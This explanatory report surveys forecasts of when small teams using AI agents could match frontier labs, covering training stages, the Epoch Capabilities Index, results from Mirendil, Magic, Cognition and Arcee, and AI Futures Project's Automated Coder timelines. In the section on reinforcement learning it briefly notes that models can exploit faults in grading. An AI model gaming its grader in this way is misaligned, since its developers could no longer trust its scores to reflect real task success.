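# Forecasts of when AI-assisted small teams could match frontier AI labs

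## What would it mean for a small team to match a frontier lab?

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. In late 2026 the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have relied on large expert staffs, but AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task by writing code, running it and acting on the results) now write most of their code. If agents can take over most of the technical staff's work, a team of one to a few dozen people might build a model that used to take hundreds. When that happens depends a good deal on what counts as a match and what a lab needs besides staff.

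It also affects how many organisations could build such a system. Each additional developer is another chance for someone to build something dangerous, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect accidents and misuse to become more likely as the number grows. Having more developers also makes power less concentrated in any one company or government.

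### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a model starts with data. Engineers gather text, code and images from the public web and licensed collections, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. This requires people who can write software that processes trillions of words, and people who can judge which material makes a model better.

Researchers next test their ideas on much smaller models, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They might try a different network structure, a different mix of data, or a change in how far each training step moves the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then fit a curve to the small results and extrapolate it to the large run. This stage has needed research scientists, and the scarce skill among them is research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running and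 interpret their results.

The next step is pretraining, the large first training run. Training goes through the prepared data piece by piece and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts the next piece better. This takes many thousands of chips running at once for weeks or months. Engineers have to split the model across the chips, write the kernels (the low-level routines that each chip executes), restart the run when hardware fails, and notice when the learning goes wrong. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

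Reinforcement learning turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start by training the model on examples of good answers. The model then attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People have to write the tasks and graders, and check that the model is solving the tasks and not exploiting faults in the grading. Labs have used software engineers for this, along with outside experts in law, medicine and other fields.

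Testing goes on throughout and increases before release. Evaluation staff measure what the model can do, and security specialists and scientists try to get it to do harm.

字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports an industry rule of thumb that training a model with 500 billion parameters takes at least several dozen people, and that big companies often assign hundreds. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, describes a common belief that competitive pretraining takes a team of about a hundred, with full-time specialists in architecture, data cleaning, cluster operations and kernels. Both are journalists' accounts of what people in the industry assume, so they give little more than an order of magnitude.

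### The inputs, and two kinds of small team

It helps to separate four inputs: skilled labour, compute, data and know-how.

Skilled labour is the hours of expert work the stages above require. Agents supply this input most directly. Compute is the computation used to train, test or run models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or money. A developer needs it for small experiments and graded attempts as well as the main run, and a team that relies on agents needs more to run them. Data includes the public web, which is open to nearly everyone. It also includes licensed archives, records of how customers use a product, and tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, most of which are not openly available.

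Know-how, which is harder to define, includes knowing which methods work, which settings fail and what to try when a training run goes wrong. Much of it is in the memories and internal code of people who have done the job before. Stanford CRFM (2021), a university research centre, tried to train models with the same design as the smaller versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI had described two years earlier. The largest had 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet the team found the work less straightforward than it had hoped. AI agents probably have some of this knowledge already, because their training data includes public write-ups like this one, but they are much less likely to have what the labs have never published.

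Some of the know-how is about choosing what to attempt. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, describes how projects typically go wrong. A team gets a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and trains on whatever data it can find. Six months later nobody uses the model because nobody had asked what it was for, and more programmers, human or AI, would not have saved the project.

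There is some disagreement about which input is scarce. Pilz and colleagues caution that large amounts of compute do not guarantee a powerful model, because training at scale is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers. In 2026 the startup Mirendil had a single researcher direct agents through a pretraining run. 杨 reports that the company sees the bottleneck shifting from specialist labour to compute, data and the researcher's judgement. Mirendil sells tools for automating AI research, so it has a commercial interest in this being true. The two positions are compatible if agents have become good enough since 2023 to do much of the engineering.

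"Small team" here means few people, whatever their budget, so the term covers two very different kinds of organisation. Mirendil has few people but plenty of money and expertise. It raised $1 billion in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), and its founders had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a project with little compute as well as few people, in which the developer trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters using one chip at a time.

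Agents can remove the need to hire for both well-funded startups and hobbyists, but only the startups can pay for a large training run. So a forecast that "small teams" will reach some level might mean a handful of these startups or thousands of hobbyists, which would be very different outcomes.

### Effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

To say how far one developer is behind another, forecasters need a common scale. Raw training compute is a poor one, since methods improve and a given amount of compute buys a better model each year. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gains from better algorithms and data:

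effective compute = C × S

Here C is training compute and S is software efficiency relative to a reference date. If a new method reaches the same capability as the old one with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

The definition depends on the phrase "the same capability", so using it requires a separate measure of capability. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this point when explaining why its model now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default. The group also says it increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute determines capability at all.

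The ECI comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. The difficulty is that no model has taken every test, and old tests stop being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C_m for each model and a difficulty D_b for each benchmark together, from all the available results. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is then an S-shaped function of the distance between the two:

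expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

The benchmark's slope, α_b, sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about half. Epoch AI publishes C_m as the ECI.

The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

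On this scale, the best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. The best public score as of November 2026 is 174, which Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that month for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A rise of 14 points a year from the June record would have led to about 168 by then, so recent progress has been faster than the trend. But each score has a margin of error of a few points, and one release is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

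The index has weaknesses that matter for comparisons with small teams. A highly specialised model can score low while being excellent in its own field. Developers can also tune their models to do well on known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

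### Two kinds of match

A fixed-level match means building a system as capable as the frontier was at a stated past date, while a current-frontier match means building one as capable as the best system that exists at the time.

An imaginary team's best model scored 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150. In November 2026, the team releases a model that scores 150. It has achieved a fixed-level match with the frontier of August 2025, but the frontier has since risen to 174.

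| | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary team | 138 | 150 |
| Frontier | 150 | 174 |
| Gap in ECI points | 12 | 24 |
| Time since the frontier first passed the team's score | about 8 months | about 15 months |

The team reached its target and is now twice as far behind.

Pilz and colleagues explain why small teams can match a fixed level of performance while the current frontier stays out of reach. In their model, a developer invests i dollars. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. This produces what they call the access effect, in which a given level of performance requires less and less investment, so more developers can afford it. It also produces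 the performance effect, in which a given investment yields more and more performance, so the biggest spenders keep advancing the frontier.

The same point comes out in ECI terms. AI Futures Project models the index as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. With k for the slope of that line, the gap between a lab and a small team is

gap = k × log(C_lab / C_team) + k × log(S_lab / S_team)

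An algorithmic improvement that everyone gets multiplies S_lab and S_team by the same factor, so it leaves the gap unchanged even as it helps the team pass older records. To close the gap, the team has to raise its compute faster than the lab does or find better methods than the lab has. Pilz and colleagues observe that, up to 2023, the largest investors had instead increased their spending considerably faster than others, and that their many researchers could produce improvements that they kept to themselves.

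Agents affect this formula mainly through S, because they speed up the search for better methods. If the small team and the lab have equally good agents and can use them equally well, the gap does not change. But a lab that uses its best agents internally before selling them, and has more compute to test the agents' ideas, should gain more than the team.

Where performance has a ceiling, however, the leaders eventually can't improve much further and the others catch up. This happened with programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Which kind of match matters also depends on the concern. If the concern is that a model can find and exploit security holes in ordinary software, a fixed-level match with the first model able to do so is enough to spread that ability, however far ahead the leaders have moved. For commercial competition, or for a contest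 between attackers and defenders, the distance to the current frontier matters more.

### From automation dates to numbers of actors

Hardly any forecasters have directly asked when a small team will match a frontier lab. Most have tried to predict when work inside the leading labs will be automated. AI Futures Project, for instance, forecasts when the leading company will have an Automated Coder, meaning that it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This forecast is about one company that already has the compute, data and know-how. The group's dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it.

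Getting from such a date to a number of actors takes several more steps:

1. Automation has to extend from coding to the rest of the work, including the choice of experiments, the preparation of data, the running of the cluster and the testing.
2. Agents that good have to become available outside the lab that made them. The lab may sell access, keep the model for itself, or sell it with restrictions. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a restriction of this sort in the document that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It described measures to make the model less effective at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines.
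3. The team has to raise the money for compute and find a supplier with chips to spare.
4. It has to get hold of the data, including tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and one of its forecasters guesses that modelling data separately would push the dates back a little.
5. It has to fill the gaps in its know-how, from the agents, from published work or from people who have left a frontier lab.
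6. The finished model has to reach the target. For a fixed-level match the target stays put. For a current-frontier match it is whatever the labs have built by the time the team is done.
7. Finally, someone has to count the organisations that could get through all of these steps, and estimate how many of them would want to.

A fixed-level match depends less on the chain. A team aiming at the frontier of two years ago may get there with agents that still need a good deal of human direction, in which case it need not wait for an Automated Coder. Anyone who wants the capability but does not care about building it can bypass the chain if a leading developer releases its model's parameters, since others can then download them without paying for the training.

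An early Automated Coder could even make it harder for a small team to match the current frontier, because the leading lab would have it first and would use it to improve the models the team is trying to equal.

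## How close have small teams come so far?

The clearest test so far of whether agents can replace a pretraining staff is a Mirendil run directed by a single researcher. It produced Mirendil-Base, a base model for code, which the company announced in October 2026 under the title *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*. According to Mirendil (2026), the work took three and a half months and less than $10 million of compute.

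### One researcher directing agents

Mirendil made the task hard on purpose. The researcher could not use an existing pretraining framework or inherit any code, 字母榜 reports, and 杨 adds that the project started from an empty repository. Agents wrote the training infrastructure, model architecture, training algorithm and data pipeline, using general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX and taking some popular open-source projects as examples. By Mirendil's count, the agents wrote more than 99% of the code. The data came from public sources such as GitHub, web pages and published datasets. Mirendil says it bought no data, used no synthetic data (text that a model generates) and did no distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The company gives the model's size only as a range of 100 billion to 500 billion parameters.

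According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the agents carried out the experiments and diagnosed failures, but the researcher decided what to try and whether to believe the results. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can do the engineering in a pretraining run, but much weaker evidence about their research taste, because the researcher made those choices throughout.

Mirendil-Base was also the company's first model, so the agents that built it presumably ran on other developers' models. Mirendil kept stronger models' outputs out of its training data, but it probably still depended on paid access to a stronger model.

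### What prediction loss measures

Mirendil judged its base model by how well it predicts code. So did Magic, a startup that wants to automate AI research and published its own pretraining results in September 2026. Both did this because a base model's answers change a lot with the wording of the prompt, which makes tests of how well it performs tasks unreliable.

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that are often a few characters long. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that actually comes is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave that token. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave only 1/1,024, the loss is 10 bits. Different models cut text into different tokens, which makes loss per token a poor basis for comparison. Magic therefore adds up the loss over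 a whole text and divides by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here B is the number of bytes, and in ordinary code one byte is usually one character. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.202 means that the model could in principle compress 1,000 characters of code from the normal 8,000 bits to about 202, or about 2.5% of the original size. The text has to be held out of the training data, since otherwise a model could score well by memorising it.

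Mirendil tested its model on seven outside code repositories. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the lowest average loss, at 0.193. Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nemotron-550B-Base.

Mirendil-Base's second place makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. 字母榜 points out that Kimi K3 had already undergone post-training (all training after pretraining). Post-training usually makes a model worse at plain prediction, so Kimi K3's own base model would probably have scored better than 0.193.

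A small difference in loss can also represent a large difference in compute. In the results accompanying Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), one model had a loss of 0.222 on private code after 1.12 × 10²² FLOP of training. A larger model trained with the same recipe reached 0.194 after 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 145 times as much. Magic and Mirendil used different code and may have used different units, so these results can't be used to estimate how far Mirendil-Base trails Kimi K3, but they do suggest that the 0.029 difference in loss between those two models is not small.

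### Magic's cheaper pretraining

Unlike Mirendil, Magic aimed to reach a given loss with much less compute. It compared its models with the newest open-weight base models it could get, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. The test texts included Magic's own code, private code acquired from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that overlapped closely with its training data.

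One of Magic's models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base on code, at 0.202 bits per byte. Magic trained it with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 9.67 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's model. Magic also fitted a curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its recipe needs to reach the same loss as DeepSeek's model, which gives a 48-fold saving on code. It estimates that the run cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat all the open base models in Magic's main comparisons. Magic estimates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

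The saving came from tens of changes to the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the training objective and the data. Many changes that improve a tiny model don't help a big one. So Magic tested each change by training three models, the largest with a hundred times the compute of the smallest, and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would still help at full scale.

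The size of the advantage depends on the text. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic reports a 127-fold saving on the worked mathematics solutions, 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. The company chose its training data to favour software and AI research, and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. The headline figure of about 50 therefore applies to material that Magic cares about, and a lab building a general assistant could not expect to save as much across all subjects.

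Magic could not compare its recipe with the frontier labs' because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release their base models. It estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as compute-efficient as the older Kimi K2. On code, Magic's recipe is 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, which would make it roughly 12 times as efficient as Kimi K3's and 9 times as efficient as Muse Spark's. If these estimates are right, that is still a big lead. But the frontier labs may have found many of the same improvements and kept them private.

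### From a base model to a finished system

A base model's loss doesn't reliably predict how good the finished system that users get will be. Magic's mathematics test shows this clearly. The company gave two of its base models each a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no distillation and no earlier training on example answers. It then tested them and other companies' finished models on the same 400 private competition problems, which were harder than those in the AIME, an American contest for strong school students.

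| Model | Base model's loss on worked maths solutions (bits per byte) | Competition problems solved after further training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.678 | 65% |
| Magic, about $0.5 million run | 0.647 | 31% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic, about $4 million run | 0.587 | 72% |

DeepSeek's base model was the worst of these four at predicting mathematical solutions, but DeepSeek's finished model solved more than twice as many problems as Nvidia's. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker. Magic's $0.5 million model, which matched DeepSeek on code, solved less than half as many problems as DeepSeek's finished model.

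Magic's best result was 72%, close to the 75% it measured for Kimi K3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all the problems and Anthropic's Claude 5.1 solved 98%. The real gap may be larger than the scores suggest, because the test had no problems hard enough to find GPT-6 Astra's limit.

Magic's run was very short, and the other developers had presumably used orders of magnitude more compute on reinforcement learning. Magic's score was still climbing when the run ended, so more training would probably close some of the gap. But mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check an answer against the known one. Magic says it is still working on reinforcement learning for long tasks, where it is hard to tell which of an agent's many steps led to success or failure.

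Mirendil has gone further towards a finished product. It post-trained Mirendil-Base into Fern, a coding model that can take in up to 10 million tokens at once. Fern scored 44.2% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, lists 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 54.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 46.2% for GLM-5.2. Mirendil-Base had predicted code better than GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, but Fern scored below an earlier GLM and a smaller DeepSeek model on DeepSWE. Different companies ran these tests, perhaps with different agent software, so a gap of two points means little. The gap of almost 15 points to Claude Opus 4.8 is less likely to be due to such differences, and that was no longer Anthropic's best model when Fern appeared. Outsiders could not yet test Fern in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion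 to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that access was listed as "coming soon".

Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a much smaller model, designed for coding, that a "small team of people and agents" built from scratch in under four months. Flint is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters for each token, and it runs on a laptop. Recursive's system for automated research helped with nearly every part of the work, including the data, the training recipe and the software that runs the finished model. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, presents Flint as the startup's first step towards AI that improves itself.

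Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a software engineering test, according to *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026). Anyone can download and test the model, so its results are easier to check than Fern's. But the company says only that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and models of that size are still some way behind the labs' models. Ornith reports that its 35-billion-parameter model, which is slightly smaller than Flint, scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 85.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

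The small-team result closest to the labs came from training an existing model further, without any pretraining. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17 named authors at the coding company Cognition started with Kimi K2.7, which Moonshot had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. On FrontierCode, Cognition's own test of code quality, the resulting model scored 42.3%, up from 30.1% for Moonshot's coding version of Kimi K2.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 43.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%. On a test of fixing software in several programming languages, SWE-1.7 scored 77.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 76.8%.

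This is strong evidence that a few people can do good post-training when someone else has paid for the base model. However, the team matched other models in only one field, and those models were not quite the best of the time, since the comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Cognition also has a business and infrastructure that a new team of 17 would lack. Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to better infrastructure, more stable training, better data and new techniques for long tasks, all of which take time to develop.

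### What the prices leave out

Magic's $0.5 million covers only one run, the last in a long series that began in late 2024. The company's technical notes give the compute for three earlier generations of its model, each of which used more than the $0.5 million run. Together, the three used about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 41 times as much as that run and about two-thirds of what DeepSeek used for the final training of V4 Pro. At Magic's current price per operation, they would cost roughly $16 million to $20 million, excluding the many small experiments, the test runs at a tenth of full scale and the staff.

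DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier runs too, so the two figures are a fair comparison of final-run costs. But a new team trying to repeat Magic's result would need either Magic's recipe or the money to discover a similar one. If the recipe became public, the $0.5 million figure would be much closer to what a new team would have to spend.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Mirendil's figure of less than $10 million includes the agents' usage, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. It covers only compute, not salaries, and excludes the later training that produced Fern. It is also for the smallest of three planned models. Mirendil is training two larger ones, the biggest with between 2 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. In October it had completed 80% of the training for the middle model and 19% for the biggest. Those runs will better test whether one person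 with agents can handle pretraining at the largest scale, where hardware faults and unstable training cause more trouble.

Spending by Arcee, an American startup of about thirty people, is a useful check on these prices because the company relied less on agents. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The company put the cost of the whole Trinity family of models at about $20 million, including salaries, data and six months of work. In Arcee's own comparison, the lightly post-trained version it released was roughly level with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta had released nine months earlier and that was not at the frontier even then.

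Thirty people could already pretrain a large model from scratch before the agents of late 2026 existed. Agents seem to have cut the number of people needed for such a project from dozens to one or a few. It is less clear how much money they save, because Arcee's total cost included staff and several models, while Mirendil's covered only the compute for one.

Arcee's headcount also leaves out the staff of DatologyAI, the company that prepared its training data. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), a speaker, Singh, described using synthetic data at web scale for Trinity Large. Most of it was rephrased text, in which an existing model writes several new versions of a passage so that the new model is trained on the same information in different words. A small team can get more out of public data this way, but it needs an existing model to do the rewriting.

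One person without millions of dollars gets much less far. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes a model that he wrote in the evenings, debugged on a consumer graphics card and trained for 43 hours on eight rented chips. The $998 covers the chip rental but not his time. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines results from a range of language tests, compared with 0.2565 for OpenAI's GPT-2. It therefore clearly matches a fixed level of performance, that of a model from 2019.

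### How expert the few people were

Mirendil's researcher worked at a company where many people had done this kind of work before. The Next Web (2026) reports that the two founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. At Google, Neyshabur had co-led the team behind Minerva, a model for mathematics. According to 字母榜, Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research, which is very close to what Mirendil now sells. The company has only about 20 people, and the others also came from leading labs.

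Kleiner Perkins' *mirendil building the system that builds systems* praises the team highly, as one would expect from an investor. It describes one member as an Olympiad medallist who was an early student researcher at OpenAI. Recursive's team is also experienced. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of Salesforce, and Yuandong Tian, a former Meta researcher.

Magic learned at least some of what it knows from failed training runs. Its first attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and it had to find the bugs and build a stable foundation before it could work on efficiency. Magic says it is probably the smallest team training trillion-parameter models, but it doesn't give its headcount or say how much of the work agents did. Its result is therefore better evidence of how much good algorithms can improve efficiency than of how much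 human work agents can replace.

All this makes it hard to tell how much of the expertise the agents supplied. Someone who has worked on frontier models knows what a healthy training run looks like and can tell when an agent's explanation of a failure is wrong. Mirendil expects that chip designers, robotics labs and hospitals will be able to train their own models with its tools. That may be right, but nobody has yet tested it by giving the same agents and the same $10 million to competent engineers who have never worked at a frontier lab. 字母榜 concludes that Mirendil has barely lowered the barrier for ordinary people, because of the cost and because few engineers could direct agents through a project of this size.

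Small teams have reached the pretraining stage. A single expert working with agents can now produce a base model that predicts code better than several good open-weight models, although open-weight models trail the frontier and agents have a more mixed record across research tasks more broadly. Small teams have not shown that they can turn their own base model into a finished system as good as the labs' best, even in coding. Cognition came near the labs by starting from Moonshot's work, while Mirendil and Magic started from their own and ended up further away. There is less evidence about general skill because nearly all these teams chose to work on code and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer.

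## When is AI expected to take over coding at the leading labs?

Agents did nearly all the coding in Mirendil's run, but an expert still had to direct them. At the leading lab, AI has to compete with hundreds of excellent engineers. The most detailed public forecasts of when it will take over their coding come from AI Futures Project. In April 2026, two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030, meaning that each thought it as likely as not to happen by then. In November, they and their co-authors made their forecasts much earlier. They now expect AI to be able to take over all AI research, including coding, during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

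The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later by years since 2025, sometimes because AI improved and sometimes because the forecasters found mistakes in their models. The November change is based mainly on one assessment of one company, which kept most of the key evidence secret.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a fictional lab in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The forecast behind it used a milestone called the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI system that meets two numerical conditions:

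- Using 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, those agents would finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The agents must also handle tasks in any of the researchers' specialities. People would still decide which experiments to run, because the definition covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them. To meet the definition, a lab with 500 research engineers would need to be able to run 15,000 such agents on 5% of its compute.

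AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new forecasting model released that December, changed the milestone to the Automated Coder, an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's test is whether the AI, if brought back to the present day, would get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI.

An Automated Coder is somewhat easier to achieve, since its definition sets no minimum speed and no limit on the compute the agents use. The change also suits the new model, in which AI automates coding first and research taste afterwards, because the Automated Coder marks the end of the coding stage.

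### How the dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (automates coding and research) | All authors: likely during 2027 |

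*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought most likely. Their medians were later because they also gave some weight to dates decades away. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings on this point after news coverage of their December forecasts.

In 2025, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original forecast, predicted the latest dates. One of the forecast's two methods started from an AI that had nearly reached the ceiling on a set of well-specified research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate it would take to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work at a lab.

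| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unforeseen difficulties | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about longer tasks. It expected other factors to cause the delay, above all work that has no test the agent can use to check whether it has succeeded.

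With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the earlier 2025 model that extrapolates task length. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The earlier model had not properly allowed for improvements getting harder to find. Slower expected growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of compute for experiments, and new values for other inputs each added roughly a year.

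Some of this came from fixing a bug. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the halfway value to be 1 + 0.1 × √75 = 1.87. Their code instead calculated 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06, which greatly overstated how much AI would help researchers along the way. They estimate that the bug made the median about nine months earlier in the model with the gaps.

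Four months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates back towards the present, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. With new models, task length had kept growing at the fast rate seen since 2024, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

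The August 2026 update changed the method more than the dates. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the version of the model based on coding uplift gave a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to figures a reader copied from AI Futures Project's website. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Under his settings, the model gave 70% and nearly 90% for those dates, which he thought too confident.

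Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more cautious in the spring. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of his post, gives his chances of an Automated Coder as 11% by the end of 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 and 39% by the end of 2028, with a median of mid-2031. His reasons resemble FutureSearch's. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the tasks would have to be much shorter, roughly hours or days. Little of today's AI research is that easy to check, although labs might find ways to reorganise the work.

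### Three ways to set the date

The AI Futures Model simulates how compute, staff and AI labour raise the leading lab's effective compute. To predict when the lab will have an Automated Coder, the model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute that requires, which nobody can measure yet. Since August, AI Futures Project has estimated this in three ways and taken a weighted mixture of the results.

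The oldest method uses the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Forecasters extend the trend until it reaches the length an Automated Coder would need, but no one knows what that length is. In 2025, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median estimate was six weeks.

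There is also a dispute about the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth each doubling takes equally long, and under superexponential growth each takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a superexponential version in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

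4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

If the count starts in March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Critics of the 2025 model objected that this date is the same whether the AI starts from tasks of 15 minutes or one second. The date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI was in 2025.

The group replies that AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a fair reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't help predict when. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential with his other settings unchanged, which delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of the most recent models, the forecast was 2030. The group conceded in its August update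 that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions", which is one reason it looked for other methods.

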